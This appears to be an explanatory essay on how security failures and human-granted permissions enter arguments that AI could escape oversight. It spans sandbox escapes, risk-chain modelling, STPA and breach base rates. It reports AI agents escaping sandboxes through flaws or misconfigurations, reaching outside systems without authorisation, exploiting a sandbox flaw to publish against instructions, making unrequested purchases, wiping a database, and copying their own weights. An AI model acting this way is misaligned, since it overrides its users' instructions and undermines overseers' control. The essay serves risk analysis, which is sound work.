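# Security failures and human permissions in arguments that AI could escape oversight

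## What it means for an AI to escape oversight

An AI system escapes oversight when its actions have real effects and the people responsible for it cannot see what it is doing, correct it or stop it. Researchers and legislators mostly call this "loss of control". Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry decades ago. It became a practical question once companies began to sell AI systems that act on email accounts, source code and company databases as well as answering in a chat window.

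The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree widely about how likely a severe case is. Some think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. According to the report, a severe case would require an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Security and permissions help determine whether the system gets that opportunity. Even a system with dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies can do little if it has no access to anything, so any argument for catastrophe has to explain how the system becomes able to act.

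### The terms, with an ordinary example

Suppose a programmer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests. The shop's agent can read the files in the project folder, run commands on the programmer's computer and log in to a test database with a stored password. That password is a *credential*, as is any key or token that proves to a computer system that its holder may enter. The shop may also make the agent run its commands in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to other systems.

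*Oversight* in this setting is the programmer's ordinary ability to read the log of what the agent did, undo a change and press stop. Any one of these can fail while the others still work. For example, a programmer who never opens the log can still press stop.

*Permission* is authority to act that people give an AI system, whether by choice, by default, or by failing to withdraw it. The programmer chose to point the agent at the project folder, but nobody chose to run the agent's commands with all the rights of the programmer's own account, which is the default. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such choices, reports that agents currently use the permission system of the computer's operating system, which was not designed for such fine distinctions. If the password still works a month after the repair, the shop has given permission by failing to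 revoke it.

A *security failure* is access gained against the owner's rules through a software flaw, a weak or exposed credential, or a faulty configuration. For example, it would be a security failure if a bug in the operating system let the agent into the payroll folder, which the shop had closed to it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates an AI system's permissions from what it calls affordances, the resources and openings through which the system can affect the world. A system may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but not be authorised to publish, or it may be authorised to publish but have no connection to the site. It needs both the permission and the affordance to publish, unless a security failure supplies the missing one.

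### From the box to the open network

Early proposals, by contrast, began with an AI that had no connections at all. Eric Drexler, best known for writing on nanotechnology, argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, and examine what they produced before using it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He described a person locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The escape in this example happens because the masters follow the advice, not because the prisoner breaks through a barrier. Vinge also objected to Drexler's idea of building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough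 to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition between people would favour unrestricted machines.

The philosopher David Chalmers sketched a stricter box in a 2009 talk, which the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) summarises: create the AI inside a simulated world, let no information in from outside, watch it without letting it detect the watchers' reactions, and go slowly. In the paper that followed, he judged that a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world almost certainly would. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a narrower design, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and still found the challenges considerable. Other people used role-play games to test whether an AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, with one player taking the part of the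 AI.

These arguments assumed a closed system with someone guarding the way out, and Vinge's prisoner needed years of fast thinking to escape. Customers now buy agents for their connections to other systems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two agent systems tested for security holes both let agents run any code with excessive privileges, open any file and make outbound network connections.

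Boxes are still in use as sandboxes, especially for testing new models, and people are still pessimistic about them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, published in September 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing the test environment, because the agents will be much more capable six months later. Cotra's point is about relying on sandboxes alone, so it is no reason to stop using them.

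### Breaking in and being let in

Software gains the power to act either by exploiting a security failure or by getting permission from people. Stix and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe a future AI system that has acquired the access it needs "through humans or independently".

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes two recent incidents in which AI models got outside their sandboxes. Internal OpenAI models left their test sandbox through a vulnerability in supporting software. One of Meta's internal models reached the internet because people had configured its sandbox wrongly, so it had no barrier to defeat.

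Anthropic found a similar security failure in July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and identified three incidents, covering six runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live.

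A stray credential is harder to classify. Suppose someone at the shop saved the password for the live customer database in a text file in the project folder. The agent has permission to read the folder, so reading the file breaks no rule, but logging in to the database does. The event could be classified as a permission, because the agent was allowed to read the password, or as a security failure, because it was able to enter a database it wasn't allowed to use.

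Agents can also do more than they were instructed to do. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Stix and colleagues describe two cases that did more damage. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The people running a production database told a coding agent to change nothing but left it with the system permissions to make changes, and it wiped the database.

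Rules about what an agent may do often lack a mechanism to enforce them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, includes a category for designs that have no known means of enforcement and depend on the agent's best effort to comply. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that mobile phones offer a better model, in which an app has to declare what it needs, the user grants or refuses it, and the phone enforces the user's decision. Under that model, a weather tool should not need access to private emails, and a tool that summarises text should not send anything over the network without explicit authorisation. The paper also found that current agents provide only limited controls of this kind.

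Anyone estimating the risk needs a rule for classifying mixed cases. A workable rule is to count an event as a security failure if a technical barrier failed or the owner wrongly believed one was in place, as with the misconfigured sandbox and the password in the text file. If only an instruction prohibited the act, as with the wiped database, the event belongs under permissions. Other rules would also work if they put each event in only one category, since an estimator who lists exposed passwords under both counts the same danger twice. The classification also affects the remedy, because a software patch can't revoke access that somebody granted on purpose.

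### Four levels, from sandbox exit to catastrophe

Public counts of "loss of control" mix very different events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that AI systems escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully in more than 300 real-world incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. Official definitions also vary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which Stix and colleagues note would, read literally, include an AI system that cheats on a test. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An estimate of how likely loss of control is under the European definition therefore can't be used as an estimate under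 theirs. It helps to separate four things that an agent might do.

**Leaving a sandbox** requires a way out of only one environment. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an internal OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could post its results on a public code-sharing site, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's Slack channel. An agent in that position has a network connection but no authority anywhere else. Its operators may be watching the whole time, in which case it has not escaped oversight.

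**Gaining access to outside systems.** Outside systems have other owners, with their own rules, passwords and staff who watch for intruders, so a flaw in the sandbox is not enough to get in. In July 2026, OpenAI models entered the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before Hugging Face detected and contained them. An agent whose users gave it network access from the start has no sandbox to leave, so it begins at this stage.

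**Staying active after people try to stop it.** An agent normally runs on computers that its developer or customer controls, so they can switch it off. To stay active after that, it would need a copy of itself running on other machines and a way to keep using them while people who now know about it try to shut it down. The obstacles at earlier levels were mostly fixed in advance, but from this level on they also include people who respond to what the agent does.

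The evidence is limited, and as of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Models could not reliably complete other key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. The test results that Bengio and colleagues chart come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

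This is also the level at which an escape from oversight can last. The earliest of Anthropic's six runs dated from April, but the company identified them only in July, so for about three months nobody had seen what happened. The episode did not test whether the staff could have stopped the agent.

**Causing a catastrophe.** An AI system that nobody can switch off might still do only modest damage. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to control something that very many people depend on and do harm faster than they could contain it. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to estimate the size of such outcomes. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios but could attach an economic cost to only 12, ranging from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government had used for a cyberattack of national significance.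 They call anything below it "deviation", and they put everything seen in the real world up to late 2025 in that category. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in a middle band of great but containable harm, and four end in human extinction. The other 28 scenarios were too vague to cost, which suggests that writers have described the final step loosely.

The order reflects typical difficulty, and an agent need not go through every stage in sequence. An agent with permission to operate a power grid could do great harm before anyone tried to shut it down, so it would not have to resist a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the criticality of the systems an AI interacts with as a separate factor, alongside access and permissions.

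Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, use similar numbers for a different purpose, to rate the state of the evidence across AI systems. Their warning levels run from 0 to 5 according to where worrying behaviour has appeared and how widely. Level 1 means it has appeared only in research settings, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in live use, and Level 5 means that control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised. Their institute put the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. That rating would not change merely because one agent had got further than another.

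### Two meanings of "weak link"

"Weak link" can mean the safeguard most likely to fail, as a security engineer uses it, or the premise with the least support, as someone judging an argument uses it. In arguments that AI could escape oversight, the weaker a safeguard is, the better supported the premise that it will fail.

If a sandbox leaks, it is a weak link in the defence, which makes the premise that an agent can escape it a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox fails in nine out of ten serious attempts. The probability that a given attempt succeeds is then 0.9. If the sandbox fails only once in a thousand attempts, the probability is 0.001, and an argument that rests on a single attempt is weak. A sceptic who hears, correctly, that security is the weak link is therefore wrong to conclude that the case for catastrophe must be shaky.

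A premise can also lack support because nobody has tested the safeguard properly. This is roughly the case for the premise that an AI could stay active after a shutdown attempt, which has been tested in only a few experiments on old models. A lack of evidence that the safeguard fails does not show that it works, so anyone who assigns this premise a low probability needs other grounds for doing so. Sandboxes, however, have already failed publicly several times in one year. The premises with the least support come later in the argument, where an agent outlasts the people trying to stop it and then does far more damage than any AI incident has so far.

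## Writing the argument out step by step

The claim "AI could escape and cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a date, which systems the AI would have to reach, or how much damage would count. Before anyone can assign it a probability, they have to break it into separate claims that could later be judged true or false. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

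### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith looks at one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and he sets a deadline of 2070. He calls the systems he worries about APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands what it would gain from having power over people. These are his premises in shortened form, with the probabilities he gave in 2021:

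1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
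5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Each figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the 40% for premise 5 applies only if the $1 trillion of damage has already occurred. Because the figures are conditional, Carlsmith can multiply them together to get 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note about the change gives only the new total.

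He tells readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The result also depends on the date, since someone who thinks APS systems already exist would replace the 65% with 100%. Leaving the other premises unchanged, that gives about 8%.

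The number of premises is partly a choice. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the same argument with an AI system's awareness of its own situation as a separate precondition. Critics, including Nate Soares, object that splitting the claim into a string of requirements makes the total too low. Their objection concerns how the steps are combined. The wording of the steps also leaves a gap, since none of Carlsmith's six premises covers how the AI gets access to anything.

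### Where the access is hidden

Most of the human permission in the argument is covered by the word "deployed". Carlsmith uses "deployment" for the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence. He adds that this can happen gradually, through many separate decisions that each give an agent somewhat more influence. Those decisions are permissions, and the incentives in premise 2 and the attractiveness in premise 3 are reasons why people would grant them.

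Carlsmith treats security failures as "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment or gains influence in some other way that nobody approved. He thinks this could happen, but he sees the key risk in the growing number of people who will want to deploy such systems on purpose. His premises reflect that judgement. Premise 3 is about systems that look attractive to deploy, but a system could break out without looking attractive to anyone. He acknowledges in a footnote that his premises don't cover this case, which is one reason he calls the estimate a lower bound.

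Premise 5 involves more security failures and more human permissions. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI system could gain power includes hacking, control of automated infrastructure such as factories and electrical grids, and help from people it has paid or persuaded. The hacking depends on security failures, and people who are paid or persuaded may hand over access themselves. The same 40% also depends on whether anyone stops the system, which Carlsmith calls "correction". Correction might be easy if a laboratory noticed that an AI system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the system down. It would be much harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

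This makes the argument difficult to update. If companies turn out to be giving agents far more authority than anyone expected in 2021, the estimate should rise. But that change affects premises 2, 3, 4 and 5 at once, and none of the four figures represents access alone. Evidence that software is easier or harder to break into has no obvious place in the argument either.

Newer breakdowns can have the same gap. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to continue despite monitoring. A developer could measure all three in a model and still not know what its customers will connect the model to.

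### The chain with access made visible

The part of the argument that runs from a dangerous system to a catastrophe can be written in four steps:

1. An AI agent attempts a harmful action.
2. It has the access that the action requires, because security fails **or** because people grant it.
3. People do not stop it in time.
4. The effect is catastrophic and lasting.

Safety engineers have two standard ways of drawing this, event trees and fault trees. A 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety was the first to use them on a large scale, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). An *event tree* starts from something that goes wrong and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. A *fault tree* starts from the bad outcome and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND where the outcome needs all of them and with OR where any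 one is enough. The four steps are the path through an event tree on which every safeguard fails. The access step is a small fault tree with an OR in it.

Joining security failure and human permission with "or" rather than "and" greatly changes the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a sufficient security failure is 30%, the chance of a sufficient permission is 40%, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one is 58% (30% plus 40%, minus the 12% chance of both). A drafter who lists the two as successive steps, so that security has to fail *and* people have to grant access, gets 12%. In this example, even perfect security would leave a 40% chance that people give the agent the access it needs.

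The steps are in logical order, which may differ from the order of events. An agent often has a password or a set of rights long before it attempts any harm. The access step concerns whether the agent has that access when it makes the attempt.

Each step also needs a test that someone could apply afterwards. The table gives a test for each step of an invented case, in which an agent helps an electricity company plan its maintenance.

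| Step | It happened if | It did not happen if |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempt | The agent begins actions that would cut off power to a large region, and nobody responsible intended this | The agent only describes such actions in an answer |
| Access through a security failure | The agent can operate the switches although the company had closed them to it, or wrongly believed it had | The barrier holds |
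| Access through permission | The company gave the agent authority over the switches, left it on by default or never withdrew it | The agent can only read the maintenance schedule |
| Not stopped in time | The first large blackout begins before staff can halt the agent or reverse its changes | Staff disconnect the agent while the lights are still on |
| Catastrophic and lasting | The damage passes a limit fixed in advance, and people cannot restore what they lost within a fixed period | Power returns the next day |

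Whether an attempt counts as harmful depends on what the agent does, not on its motives. Stix and colleagues write that a loss of control could start with misalignment, in which the system pursues the wrong goals, or with "pure malfunctions", which could occur even if researchers had solved alignment. Carlsmith's premises cover only power-seeking that comes from problems with a system's objectives, so the rewritten chain is broader than his. An estimator may prefer the narrower version, but then has to exclude accidents caused by pure malfunctions from the evidence too.

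The phrase "in time" needs a deadline, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its definition of lost control. An AI developer has lost control of its internal agents when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. If somebody presses a working stop button an hour too late, that counts as a failure. The paper points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring systems that review an agent's session after it has ended. A warning from such a system may arrive after the company has already adopted the agent's code.

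"Catastrophic and lasting" needs two thresholds, one for severity and one for duration. Stix and colleagues use a similar pair of measures, one for how many people an event affects and how badly, and one for how difficult the harm is to interrupt. The severity thresholds in use differ widely. Stix and colleagues begin to speak of loss of control at $1.4 billion. Carlsmith's fourth premise sets the threshold at $1 trillion, about 700 times as much, and his fifth requires far more.

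### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In the framework that Stix and colleagues propose, access is a condition that builds up before the attempt, whereas a chain presents it as something that happens on the day. They add the *deployment context* to permissions and affordances, meaning the task an AI system performs and the setting it performs it in. A system that scans old documents for an army and one that helps the same army choose targets share a setting, but a malfunction in the second could be far worse.

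They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would have severe effects and would spread more easily because of complexity and a lack of time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. In any context, they recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, listing everything the affordance would make possible, and then restricting permissions to the minimum. They would refuse some deployments whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

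The framework shows that one decision can change several steps of the chain at once. If a company lets an agent run any code on a machine, the agent gains access and can also act without its user knowing, so people are less likely to stop it in time. Moving the agent from a document archive to a power grid leaves less time to react and raises the possible damage. An estimator therefore has to work out the probability of "not stopped in time" separately for each kind of deployment.

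Stix and colleagues also apply the framework to the long run. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. From there, they speculate, most paths eventually lead to a loss of control. Much of that argument depends on how long the state lasts. If the chance of a trigger were a constant 1% a year, it would add up to about 63% over a century but less than 10% over a decade. Their reasoning gives grounds for concern about leaving broad permissions in place indefinitely. Estimating the risk by a particular date would also require a yearly rate, which they don't provide, and they say that they offer no estimate of likelihood.

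### Accidents in which nothing failed

The engineer Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection to chains. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she said, as reported by the trade magazine Control. She argued that accidents often come from the design of a system and how its parts interact, and that safety is therefore a problem of control. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* summarizes the 2004 paper in which she introduced her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It reports another of her objections to chains, that the investigator chooses where to stop tracing the causes back and usually chooses a convenient place.

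The 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery illustrates her point. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the control board did not give operators accurate information, the emergency relief system was not designed for a large release of liquid, and trailers stood too close to a dangerous unit. Few of the causes were random equipment failures, and most of the equipment that did fail had been poorly maintained. A chain of events that began with an overfilled tower would leave out the management decisions that made the overfilling so deadly.

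STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding such problems in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Next, the analyst considers how each order could be unsafe. People might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each failure.

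Writing out the steps by which an order to shut down an AI agent could fail brings up cases that are easy to overlook in the phrase "people do not stop it in time." Barrett and colleagues describe two that don't require an AI to defeat a safeguard. In one, managers know they should take a system offline but won't, because the business depends on it or because they have staked their reputations on it. In the other, restrictions work, but people drop them because a long period without accidents makes them look unnecessary.

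Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they based on what real developers have published. They found that several safeguards could weaken together. Staff could add exceptions to the permission rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so a problem that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the others. They also found that the published documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it, though a company may well have such a person without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data and did not confirm that safeguards weaken this way in practice.

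They are also sceptical of the kind of chain set out above. They write that there is no established way to break loss of control into steps with numbers attached, and no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. They add that event trees need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. These are good reasons to distrust a precise result. But STPA gives no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found because the data they would need are not public. Someone who has to produce an estimate still needs steps. It makes sense to use STPA first, to find routes and shared weaknesses that a drafter would otherwise miss, and to write the chain afterwards. Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks as one way to keep the connections between events. These are diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on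 the others.

### The argument from checkpoints

A list of steps can also be turned against the conclusion. If a catastrophe requires so many things to happen, people should have many chances to prevent it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this argument from the popular press. Steven Pinker's was the shortest. Faced with the idea of an all-powerful and malevolent computer, he answered: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues set the reasoning out roughly as follows:

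1. A superintelligent AI could come to threaten humanity only by passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, the development of a fully automated economy, the decision to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
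4. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that human choices matter, but they doubt that most of these checkpoints would hold. They argue that once a superintelligence exists, it would not need anyone to hand over weapons or resources, since it could break into systems, earn money and manipulate people. They also expect it to foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare for them. They find the earlier decision whether to build it more promising, but say this checkpoint works only if people recognise a dangerous system beforehand and cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. They point out that no leading laboratory observed the six-month pause in AI development that a 2023 open letter called for.

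Their point about weapons corresponds to the "or" in the access step. The checkpoint argument assumes that people must grant an AI access, but a security failure could give it access instead. The claim that people would never grant an AI enough access has the same weakness, even if it is true.

Their reply is less persuasive for weaker systems. It relies on Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. An opponent with those abilities would probably get past most checkpoints, but that conclusion follows largely from the definition. An agent that is excellent at programming and mediocre at deceiving people might fail at several of them. How well each checkpoint holds against such agents is an empirical question.

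The checkpoint argument's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it is only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. Carlsmith could accept that without changing any of his numbers, since an estimate of the risk depends on how likely people are to prevent it. The managers in Barrett and colleagues' example have an opportunity to intervene every day, but that doesn't show how likely they are to take it.

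### Common faults in drafting

The easiest mistake to make is probably including steps that overlap. Someone might take "the agent evades monitoring" from one breakdown and "people do not stop it in time" from another, give each a probability of 50%, and multiply them to get 25%. But evading monitoring is one of the main ways an agent avoids being stopped. If the two nearly always occur together, the right figure is close to 50%. Writing the second step as "people do not stop it in time, *given* that it evaded monitoring" solves part of the problem, but the estimator also needs a separate branch for agents that the monitors catch and nobody stops.

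A step can also be true by definition. If "in time" means "before a catastrophe", then an agent that nobody stopped in time has caused a catastrophe, and the last step adds nothing. The table above therefore sets the deadline at the first large blackout. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar fault in another argument, that AI endangers humanity only through human failings. Its defenders can answer any counterexample by calling it another human failing, but then the claim is true of every technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

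Missing routes are harder to spot because the steps that are written down can all look correct. Carlsmith named several that his argument left out and called his result a lower bound. The four-step chain begins with a harmful attempt, so it also leaves out routes, such as a slow loss of control in which many agents do what people ask and no single action looks harmful. Someone making an estimate can add a branch for that case or state that the estimate excludes it.

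The word "access" can make a step ambiguous even in a well-built chain. "The agent has access to the hospital" could mean that it can read the appointment list or that it can change drug doses. Evidence that hospitals often allow agents to read the list is little help in estimating how often they allow agents to change doses, but a loosely worded step lets an estimator use one as evidence for the other. The step should name the system, the action the agent can perform there, and the period in which it can do so. For example, an auditor could check the claim that the agent was able to change drug doses at one or more hospitals on the day of the attempt.

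## Estimating how often software security fails

Criminals and spies have been breaking into ordinary software for decades, so the security side of the access step has a long public record. An estimator would want a *base rate* from that record, meaning how often something has happened per opportunity. Most published figures don't provide one, because they count breaches but leave out the *exposure*, the number of opportunities. For example, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches begin with a software flaw. That figure covers only successful intrusions, so it could be the same whether one attempt in ten succeeded or one in a million.

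Occasionally the numbers of attempted and successful attacks are both public. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, mentions a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents against more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100. That is a success rate of roughly 8%, but it covers only the websites that one attacker picked, so it can't be applied to a bank.

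### Flaws on the public lists

Since 2024, researchers and software makers have added more than 40,000 flaws a year to the CVE list, a public register that gives each flaw a number. As far as anyone knows, attackers use only a small fraction of them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) reports that the catalogue held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, including 245 added that year. Even if all 245 had been new discoveries, they would be well under 1% of the year's disclosures. The online dashboard *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) showed 1,590 entries on 10 May 2026, which means CISA had been adding flaws at a rate of about 300 a year since the end of 2025.

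CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of active exploitation and users can do something about it, such as installing a fix. The catalogue therefore leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that have no remedy yet. It can also lag, as one of the two flaws in a June 2026 notice, reproduced in CISA's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026), has a CVE number from 2022. The largest list in a directory run by GCVE, a vulnerability-tracking project, has 2,803 entries. This suggests that CISA's count is a minimum, but the gap doesn't measure what CISA has missed because the lists use different criteria.

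### How fast attackers and defenders move

The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecoms company Verizon, looked at how roughly 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

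Attackers are often faster than that. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the average time from disclosure to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M-Trends 2026 report* (2026). The average is negative because many attackers used *zero-days*, which are flaws exploited before anyone has announced them or the software's maker has published a fix.

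The two figures support the rough conclusion that, at any given moment, many organisations are running software with a flaw that attackers already know how to use. Subtracting one figure from the other to get 50 days of exposure would be unreliable. Minus seven is an average across flaws that attackers used, and a few flaws exploited months early could lower it a lot, while 43 days is the median time organisations took to fix flaws. Faster patching would shorten the time organisations are exposed, although it can't help against a zero-day until a patch exists.

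### How intruders get in

Verizon and Mandiant compile their reports differently but give similar figures for how often break-ins start with a software flaw. Verizon's 2026 edition combines cases from police forces, incident-response firms and national cyber-emergency teams, and covers November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations during 2025. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. In Mandiant's, the figure was 32% of the intrusions for which investigators could identify how the intruder got in. IBM's figure for the same category was 40%, as quoted by ComplexDiscovery.

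Stolen credentials were a much less common way in. They accounted for 13% of breaches in Verizon's data, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), and 9% in Mandiant's. In Mandiant's cases, phone calls that trick staff into granting access rose to second place, at 11%. Emails with the same purpose fell to 6%, from 22% in 2022, according to SecurityWeek.

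The 13% counts only the first step of a breach. Attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, according to Verizon data reported by Passwork, which sells password-management software. The larger figure matters more for an AI agent, because a company that deploys an agent has already given it some access. The agent's next step is more likely to depend on a password in a file or an account with excessive rights. Organisations are slow to correct these weaknesses. It took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions that Verizon examined at outside suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

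Human behaviour played some part in 62% of breaches, and another organisation, such as a supplier, was involved in 48%. The third-party share was 15% two years earlier and 30% in the 2025 edition (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025). These categories overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some breaches more than once. If a supplier's employee gives a password to a caller who then uses it to enter a customer's network, the breach counts as human, as third-party and as credential abuse.

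Neither report includes intrusions that nobody discovered. Verizon also depends on what its contributors choose to share, while Mandiant's data come mainly from organisations with problems serious enough to call in specialists. Verizon counts a *breach* only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so an attack that shuts down a factory without exposing any data is an *incident* and does not count towards the breach percentages. This is a serious omission when assessing the risk of catastrophe, because stolen data may matter less than which systems the intruder can operate.

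### One component in thousands of organisations

Each breach counts as a separate event in the percentages above, but in three well-known cases a single weakness affected thousands of organisations at once.

In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence hid code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December, about nine months after the first tainted updates went out. One clue was a second phone that someone had registered to an employee's account.

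Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does. Companies had built it into a huge number of products, often without knowing it was there. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw, now known as Log4Shell, that had been in Log4j since 2013. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The board also knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, so even a very widespread flaw doesn't necessarily lead to disaster.

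XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Its volunteer maintainer gradually gave more authority to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan. After about two years, the contributor used that authority to put a backdoor into new releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached only a few versions of Linux, most of them for testing.

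FireEye's staff and Freund each investigated an oddity that many people would have ignored. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors have escaped notice, and an estimate that counts only the discovered ones will be too low.

### What AI changed in 2026

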